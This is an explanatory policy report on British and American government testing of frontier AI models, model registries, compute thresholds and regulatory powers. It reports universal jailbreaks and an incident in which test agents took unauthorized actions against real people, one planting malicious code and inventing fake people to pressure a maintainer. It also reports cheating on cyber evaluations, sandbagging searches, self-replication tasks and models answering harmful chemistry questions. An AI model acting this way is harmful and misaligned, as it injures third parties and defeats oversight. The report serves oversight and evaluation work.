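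The developer then receives the findings, ideally early enough to fix problems before release. It may summarize them in its system card, a public document about a new model's abilities and risks. The public gets less information than the developer. UK AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Even the trends report doesn't name the models or companies in its own results, and it omits details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

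### What ten attempts can show

One of UK AISI's cyber ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. No model had finished the range before UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

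If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its observed success rate is 30 percent, but the result is reasonably compatible with any true rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Statisticians call this range a 95 percent confidence interval. If the true rate were 7 percent, three or more successes would happen by luck in about one of every 40 series of ten attempts. If it were 65 percent, three or fewer would be about equally rare.

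UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished the range six times in ten. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times. In July the British and American bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and it finished once (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

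| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap a great deal. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would still appear about a quarter of the time. The newer one is probably better, since it also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", that no model had finished before, but its six successes to the older one's three are not enough to prove it. Measuring a success rate near 30 percent to within 10 points either way would take about 80 attempts and up to 8 billion tokens.

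All ten attempts took place on the same network, which is another source of doubt that more attempts wouldn't remove. The model may happen to be good at exploiting the weaknesses that the network's designers built in. The network also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them, and that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That conclusion seems about right. For an official who needs to know only whether such an attack is possible, a single success is enough, and the wide intervals matter less.

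### What the British tests have found

UK AISI has found that models are improving fastest at hacking. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9 percent of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they solved about half. These tasks suit a person with one to three years of experience. No model solved any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them.

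UK AISI also estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest, so the exact doubling time is less certain than the upward trend.

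In biology, models first outscored experts on open-ended questions at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 they scored up to 60 percent higher. A model that knows more than a biologist doesn't necessarily make a novice dangerous, so an uplift study is more informative. UK AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, about 54 percent of the group with AI would have. Writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out. UK AISI says that novices with a model have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, but it gave no figures.

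UK AISI tests safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests that it should refuse. It has found one for every system it has tested, though some systems have become harder to break. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to break those of another released six months later. Simple, widely known tricks still worked on other recent systems. More capable models weren't noticeably better protected, and the institute attributes most of the difference in protection to how much work a company puts into its defenses.

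Some of the results are reassuring. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that a model was "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose, and found no model that stated this intention in its reasoning. In a trial on political questions, people who used a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the internet. The best models' success rate on 11 simplified tasks related to copying themselves onto other computers rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025. However, they struggled with the later stages and would be unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

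The most alarming result came by accident. In July 2026 UK AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs, and 17 of these came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several fake people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

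UK AISI stopped the tests within about an hour and found no resulting harm. It accepted part of the blame because some runs had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and no system was monitoring the runs live. These conditions make it hard to estimate how often a model would do such things in ordinary use. The institute then ran simulations and reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models (UK AISI, *Updates on AISI's work*).

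### What the American tests have found

Most of the evaluations CAISI has published since it was renamed in 2025 are of Chinese models. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. The best-protected DeepSeek model was 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that evaluators had planted to divert it from its task. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini did equally good work for 35 percent less on average than the DeepSeek model (Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", according to the NIST press release. CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and reported that its answers agreed with about 26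 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the best guide to CAISI's methods. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced a score that DeepSeek had published. It also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the Chinese model look bad. Two benchmarks used held-out data, meaning questions that aren't public, so DeepSeek can't have trained the model on them. The table shows six of the nine benchmarks.

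| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
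| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the last three tests, which are public, and more than 30 points behind on the first three. One explanation is that DeepSeek had tuned its model, deliberately or not, to well-known tests. Another is that some public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The second explanation surely holds for the mathematics test, where every score in the table is above 90 percent. It is less convincing for programming, where no model was close to a perfect score and the gap was 7 points on the public test and 34 on the held-out one. But the two programming tests involve different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

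CAISI used item response theory, a method from school examinations, to combine the results. The method treats a model as a student with ability θ and a task as a question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results together. It then converted ability to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

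GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point lead means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it would solve roughly 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Each score had a margin of error of 28 points, far less than the gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro led the smaller GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but that lead could be due to chance, given DeepSeek's margin and GPT-5.4 mini's margin of 46 points.

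CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. The eight-month estimate depends on CAISI's choice to give five fields equal weight. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared prices. That result was less welcome to CAISI's government, so its publication is evidence that the measurements are honest.

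In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessment reports, Transformer reported, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on July 23. The evaluators gave each model 41 recent faults in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. On average, the most capable models turned 20 of the 41 into the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 produced no attacks of this kind, but it got further than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

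### Shared tools

The two governments can compare results partly because they use the same software. UK AISI released Inspect, its open-source toolkit, in April 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a scoring rule. Evaluators can change one part and keep the others, for instance to run the same cyber tasks on a new model with the same scaffold. CAISI ran its programming and hacking tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro using an agent that comes with Inspect. UK AISI has since added a library of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents from other computers, and Inspect Scout, which searches the long records agents produce. Another of its tools, optstop, saves money by ending a test once the result is precise enough and shifting effort to results that are still uncertain.

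In July 2026, NIST opened a different kind of shared facility, the AI Technology Evaluation. Organizations submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without showing either side the other's material (NIST, 2026). This prevents developers from training on the test. Participation is voluntary, and NIST promises to publish the scores with their uncertainty.

The program is still tiny. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST hopes for hundreds of tests. In the first three, models analyze images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The tests measure whether AI is useful for particular work, not whether it is dangerous. NIST's *FAQs* also warn readers not to expect similar performance on new data, a sensible caution with so few tasks. In August, the agency published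 a draft four-stage method for organizations that would rather build their own tests (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)).

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI, also keeps its data private. The government chose the subject, and experts with doctorates reviewed the 600 questions. FedScoop reported that Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and that the best model scored about 67 percent. More worryingly, models often identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

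The published DualChem scores show how well models answer questions. Only a trial with people can show how much those answers help a beginner, though Scale AI presents the benchmark as a measure of uplift. The partnership began in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared, and several generations of models came out in that time.

### What limits the tests

Outside testers often have very little time. Their access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and some have had less than a week. UK AISI's work on a single scaffold took two weeks, so a team with a few days must largely rely on tools it already has. The institute also says it often can't fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), which a thief with a stolen copy could do. Officials may also test a different version from the one customers get. The newer Mythos checkpoint shows that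 a model can gain dangerous skill under the same name.

Tests become saturated within months, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt. A perfect record on six tasks is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 54 percent on tasks of that kind, so the institute could say that the model was very good but not how good. To get usable figures, it had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models look weaker than they are. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones". UK AISI is now building ranges with active defenders, which should stay useful for longer but will cost more to make.

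Tests can also overstate a model's skill. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the answer by a route the designers didn't intend may look more skilled than it is. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### What has a test changed?

The clearest result of government testing is that companies have fixed flaws in their safeguards. When UK AISI breaks a company's safeguards, it tells the company how, so the company can fix the flaw before criminals find it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. According to Transformer, neither card credits any to CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, since companies write the cards and some of its findings may be secret. But there is public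 evidence that British testing improved these models, and no comparable evidence about the American testing.

Delays are harder to trace to a test. The Trump administration delayed GPT-5.6 in 2026 and then approved it, but Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved, much as it was in the export controls on Mythos and Fable. Companies have also delayed work voluntarily. OpenAI paused a large training run that summer and restarted it on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

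Similar test results have also led to very different treatment. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to begin a program of more than $100 million to secure the world's most important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the skeptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks yet had a very different launch. UK AISI's first results support the skeptics on this point. Both models finished "The Last Ones" three times in ten, so the difference in their launches can't have been due to that score.

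The joint test of Kimi K3 also did not prevent the model's release. Four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, the two governments reported that the model could attack a weakly defended network and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reported that Moonshot then released the weights. Neither testing body had power over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, and the weights can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded them.

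Tests have had more effect on the people who must defend against these models. UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results with advice to businesses to install security updates promptly, control who has access to their systems and keep good logs. AISI also passes its estimates of the pace of progress to the National Cyber Security Centre, which has issued guidance on using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Such a warning is useful even when nobody can stop the release, if it comes early enough for businesses to act.

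## What would a model registry record, and do existing registers work?

Officials can only test a model if they know it exists, and a compulsory registry would make developers tell them. Under the most detailed proposal, developers would report about a dozen kinds of information on each model. Governments have built registers that collect less information, or a different kind. New York's will list companies, and the European Union's main database will list uses of AI. China's, the only one that has been running long enough to judge, lists services that officials have already vetted.

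### Two proposals

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly urged governments to find out who was training the largest models. Hadfield, a legal scholar who proposed regulatory markets, was then a policy adviser to OpenAI. Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment, and O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company. They wanted developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, to file a confidential description of each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would not have to hand over the model itself. A secure office in a department such as Commerce or Energy would keep the files, and it would be illegal to offer or use an unregistered model.

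They proposed no other duties at first, because the law already bans many of the worst uses of AI. They complained that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a full design, with Hadfield as a co-author. A developer would have to file before giving the public access to a qualifying model. The entry would cover:

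- the developer's legal name, address and emergency contacts
- the number of parameters and the computation used in training
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- an outline of the model's architecture and the hardware behind it
- which parts of the model, if any, the developer shares openly
- the security measures that protect it
- its main uses, and the results of the developer's own tests
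- how the developer monitors the model after release, and what would trigger a response.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could check only whether a developer had registered a particular model. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

Companies release many versions of a model, and at least fifty have been called GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer group similar versions into a family and submit a full entry only for the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's best by about 20 percent in parameters, computation, training data or a dangerous capability. If the largest member of a family took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a version that took 1.1 × 10²⁶ would only need to be listed by name, while one that took 1.3 × 10²⁶ would need a full entry. A company would gain little by hiding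 a dangerous model in a harmless family, because the strictest duty on any member would apply to all of them.

A developer that failed to file would pay a fine, set as a share of its turnover or as a sum per day. McKernon and colleagues don't propose a percentage. They rely more on fines for the developer's customers, who would have to check that a qualifying model was registered before using it. Banks already have a similar duty to check who their customers are. A phone maker that risks a fine won't buy from an unregistered developer, so the state needs fewer inspectors. This should work well for sales between businesses, but it would do little about a person who downloads a model and runs it at home. McKernon and colleagues accept that prosecuting individual users would waste public money.

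The timing of registration is the weakest part of the design. McKernon and colleagues would have companies register a model just before public release, because earlier filings would be less accurate and would burden companies with paperwork on experiments that never reach the public. They concede that a model could do harm before release, but leave earlier reporting to the long term. The incidents that Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed in 2026 began in test environments and did not depend on public release, so earlier reporting now looks more urgent than it did in 2024.

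### Models, developers and deployed systems

A register can list models, the companies that develop them, or deployed systems, which are products that use a model for a particular purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Thousands of these systems may run on one model.

These lists serve different people. An official worried about biological weapons needs to know which models exist and how capable they are and, after an incident, needs the name and phone number of someone at the company. A person refused a bank loan wants to know whether a program made the decision. New York City began a register for this last purpose in 2019, when a mayoral order required city agencies to list the algorithmic tools they used in decisions that affect the public. Amsterdam and Helsinki keep similar lists, which do not record who is training the next frontier model.

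### Working out a compute threshold

A company can estimate a model's training computation in advance from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

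A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 19 times less.

| Threshold | Who uses it | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission, as a guide to which models count as general-purpose | Above | Above |
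| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, for the presumption of systemic risk | Above | Below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, Illinois, New York, the revoked US rule, McKernon and colleagues | Above | Below |
| 10¹⁴ training tokens | McKernon and colleagues | Below | Below |
| 10¹² active parameters | McKernon and colleagues | Exactly at the threshold | Below |

McKernon and colleagues propose registering any model that reaches at least one of their thresholds. They would lower the computation threshold to 10²³ FLOP for models built mainly on data about nuclear, chemical or biological dangers, hacking or self-replication, and for models shown to make such work easier.

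The smaller model in the table would cross the European threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, and N in the formula should count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its training would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the European threshold, although its developer could still advertise a trillion parameters. An outsider who doesn't know the design could misjudge the training compute by a factor of 20, so officials need either the company's own figures or the power to check them.

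### Why the measure is getting weaker

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, with a range of about a year and a half to four years.

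The newest frontier models will probably stay above a fixed threshold, since the leading companies also spend more on computation. Models that match last year's frontier with a fraction of the computation will fall below it. If last year's frontier model could help a novice make a pathogen, so can a later model that matches it. The 20 percent rule for model families has the same flaw. A version trained with the same computation, but with methods that had improved for eight months, could perform as if it had used twice as much. It would need only a name on the list unless a capability test detected the improvement. McKernon and colleagues say that the thresholds will need continual revision, and they would require a new family after two years partly for this reason.

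Fine-tuning is even harder to capture. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the computation in the original run, which is enough to change how a model behaves. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. California's SB 53 counts the computation that a developer spends on later fine-tuning, but such small amounts barely change the total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. This threshold spares thousands of small businesses from filing, but it also exempts anyone who removes safeguards using less computation than that.

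A model can also do better on a hard task if it has more time to work. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on "The Last Ones". Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so an attempt of that length takes about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP if all trillion parameters are active. It would take 600,000 such attempts to match the computation used in training. The registered figure doesn't include the computation used in these attempts. Training computation can also fall while ability rises. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier.

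McKernon and colleagues would prefer to register models by what they can do, and they treat computation, data and size as stand-ins until capability tests improve. The tests have improved since 2024, but a company would have to run them before it knew whether the law applied, and a careless tester would get low scores and conclude that it didn't. Computation is still a good first filter because a company can calculate it before training starts. Officials could then use tests to decide what else the law should require of a model. The EU already allows something similar. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if it is comparably capable, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

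*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of individual models. Officials would no longer have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, and the rules could cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. But the rules would not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

New York combines the two approaches and requires registration only from companies that pass both tests. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, the state defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to register. Requiring registration from companies that pass either test would close more gaps, but it would bring in many large firms that don't build frontier models.

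### China's filings

China has the longest experience with registers. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, issued at the end of 2021, require providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion to file their name, the field of use and a risk self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Rules on synthetic media and generative AI followed, and the government's lists of synthetic-media algorithms now contain several thousand entries.

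Public chatbots and similar services must go through a stricter process. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had completed it by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. Another 105 applications that only use a registered model went through a lighter local procedure in 2024. The lists are public, and a service must display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

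A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the information the government wants. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields like medicine. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. Provincial officials review the file and try out the service before the national office decides.

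The Chinese register shows that a government can process hundreds of filings a year and check their contents while companies keep launching competitive products. But the checks mostly concern what a chatbot says, and the amount of computation used in training does not affect who must file. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not model weights that a company publishes for the rest of the world. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, lacked safeguards that stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, even though China had required filing for years.

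### The European Union's two registers

Since August 2025, a company has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, or of learning that it will. A planned training run can therefore trigger the duty long before release, which is earlier than McKernon and colleagues would require. The Commission could not fine companies for failing to comply until August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they notify on time or count their computation honestly.

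The EU's other register will be a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that grades exams, selects job applicants or scores borrowers. Providers will enter their name, the system's purpose, its status and the countries where they offer it. Entries on policing and migration will go into a section that only officials can read.

The rules governing the database were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on August 2, 2028. The law firm attributes the delay partly to trouble with technical standards. Systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, although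 those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The database will therefore be a poor guide to the systems Europeans encounter for its first few years.

Lawmakers also argued over whether companies that exempt themselves from the high-risk rules should have to register. A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk because it does only a minor or procedural task, even in a sensitive field like hiring. The Commission had proposed to spare such providers from registering, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes. The final negotiations restored the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. This was the right result, because officials would otherwise have no list of the exemptions they ought to check.

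### New York, and the federal rule that Trump revoked

From January 1, 2027, when New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the statement to list the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or the reported facts change. It also pays a share of the costs of the office that publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

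The required facts don't cover a model's size, training or abilities. That information has to come from the reports the act requires developers to publish on new models, and from the incident reports they must send to the state within 72 hours. An official could combine these into something like a model registry. The office may also ask for more in the disclosure statement, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that it can make rules.

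The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid share of costs. A full year's delay would add up to $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1 percent of revenue for the smallest covered company. For other offenses, such as failing to submit required reports or making false statements about catastrophic risk, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The registration portal opened on November 10, and a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The registration office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

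The US government tried a more ambitious approach in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies were to describe their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports that would also cover the next six months. This would have given officials information about models still in training, which neither New York's disclosure statement nor the McKernon design provides.

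The department never finished the rule. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached the main threshold, and by Epoch AI's estimates the first models above 10²⁶ FLOP came out in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether federal reporting would have helped.

### The objections

#### Paper compliance

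Critics say that a registry will list only honest companies, because dangerous ones will ignore it. In New York's case, they can add that the large developers are already well known. Registers do fail because organisations ignore them. The *Guardian* reported in November 2024 that no British government department had listed an AI system on the register of public algorithms since ministers said its use would become compulsory.

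Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who comply to be harmless, but replied that a simple duty makes evasion itself suspicious, so the police know where to look. That is true only if somebody notices the evasion. Checking customers, cloud computing records and published models against the register would help, as would having people who can tell whether a filing is plausible. McKernon and colleagues want government staff to run the registry because the work would teach them to judge what companies report. An office with one or two employees can keep a list of names, but it can't compare a developer's claims with its own test results, as a national technical agency that already tests models could.

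#### Trade secrets

A full entry would interest competitors and spies, because it would describe how a company built its model and where its security is weak. Governments have lost sensitive records before. In 2015 the US government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office.

The simplest protection is to collect less. Neither proposal would put model weights or training data in the registry, and New York's form collects little that a thief would want. According to Wiley, companies may also cut trade secrets from the reports they publish in New York if they justify the cuts and keep records. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests sharing the more sensitive incident reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, so that states wouldn't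 have to build new systems for exchanging confidential files.

Secrecy has drawbacks too. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't see whether the office acts on them. McKernon and colleagues count less public scrutiny and less resistance from AI companies as advantages of a private registry. That may help a bill pass, but it is a poor reason to keep harmless facts from the public. A registry could publish a model's name, developer, release date and range of training computation while keeping its architecture and security measures secret.

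#### Open-weight models

Officials can tell a company to switch off a closed model, but removing an open-weight model from a register doesn't stop people who have already downloaded it from running it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that open models may need stricter checks before release.

Registration before release would at least give officials some warning. Penalties on customers are more troublesome. If a Chinese developer ignored an American registry, every American business that used its open model would break the law, including hospitals and startups, even though the developer was the one that failed to register. Exempting open models would solve that problem but leave a large gap in the registry. A better rule might let an American company that hosts the model register it on the developer's behalf, using public information. The entry would be incomplete, but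 officials would know who was offering the model and could test it themselves.

#### A step towards licensing

Opponents of licensing have good reason to read the registry proposals closely. McKernon and colleagues recommend that a registry include no licensing requirement, and they deny that it is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. Yet they list licensing, compulsory off switches, limits on access and audits among the measures a registry would make possible. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an important first step where policymakers want licensing. They would also let officials remove a developer from the registry for filing false information, which would amount to a ban because using an unregistered model would be illegal.

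China's filing process is the clearest example of this, because it already works much like licensing for public chatbots. In September, two months before New York's registration portal opened, Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards like a "kill switch".

A law can keep a register from becoming a licensing system by denying officials the power to refuse a complete and truthful filing. Section 1428 gives New York's office no stated power to do so, and a federal law could go further by requiring officials to accept such a filing within a few days. John Bailey takes a similar middle position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A register would make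 it easier for legislators to introduce licensing later, but they would still have to pass a law giving officials the power to refuse filings.

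## What should the agency be allowed to order?

Officials who know that a model is dangerous can't necessarily do anything about it. The British and American testers who warned about Kimi K3 in July 2026 had no power to delay its release. A legislature can give an agency much more authority than that. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

1. Voluntary testing. Developers may bring their models to the agency.
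2. Mandatory access. Developers must let the agency test their models, but they can release them whatever the result.
3. Mandatory audits. Developers must hire outsiders to check their models or safety practices.
4. Corrective orders. The agency can tell a developer to fix a particular fault.
5. Emergency halts. The agency can stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.
6. Licensing. Developers can't release a model until the agency approves it.

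This ranking is only rough, since an audit law with heavy fines may restrain companies more than a halting power that nobody uses. Only licensing keeps a model off the market until the agency approves it, which matters most when the agency is slow, understaffed or unsure.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

American policy relies on the weakest of these options. Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of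 CISA and others.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. The public launch may come some time after this limited release.

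The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. It also gives CAISI no role by name. The three lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

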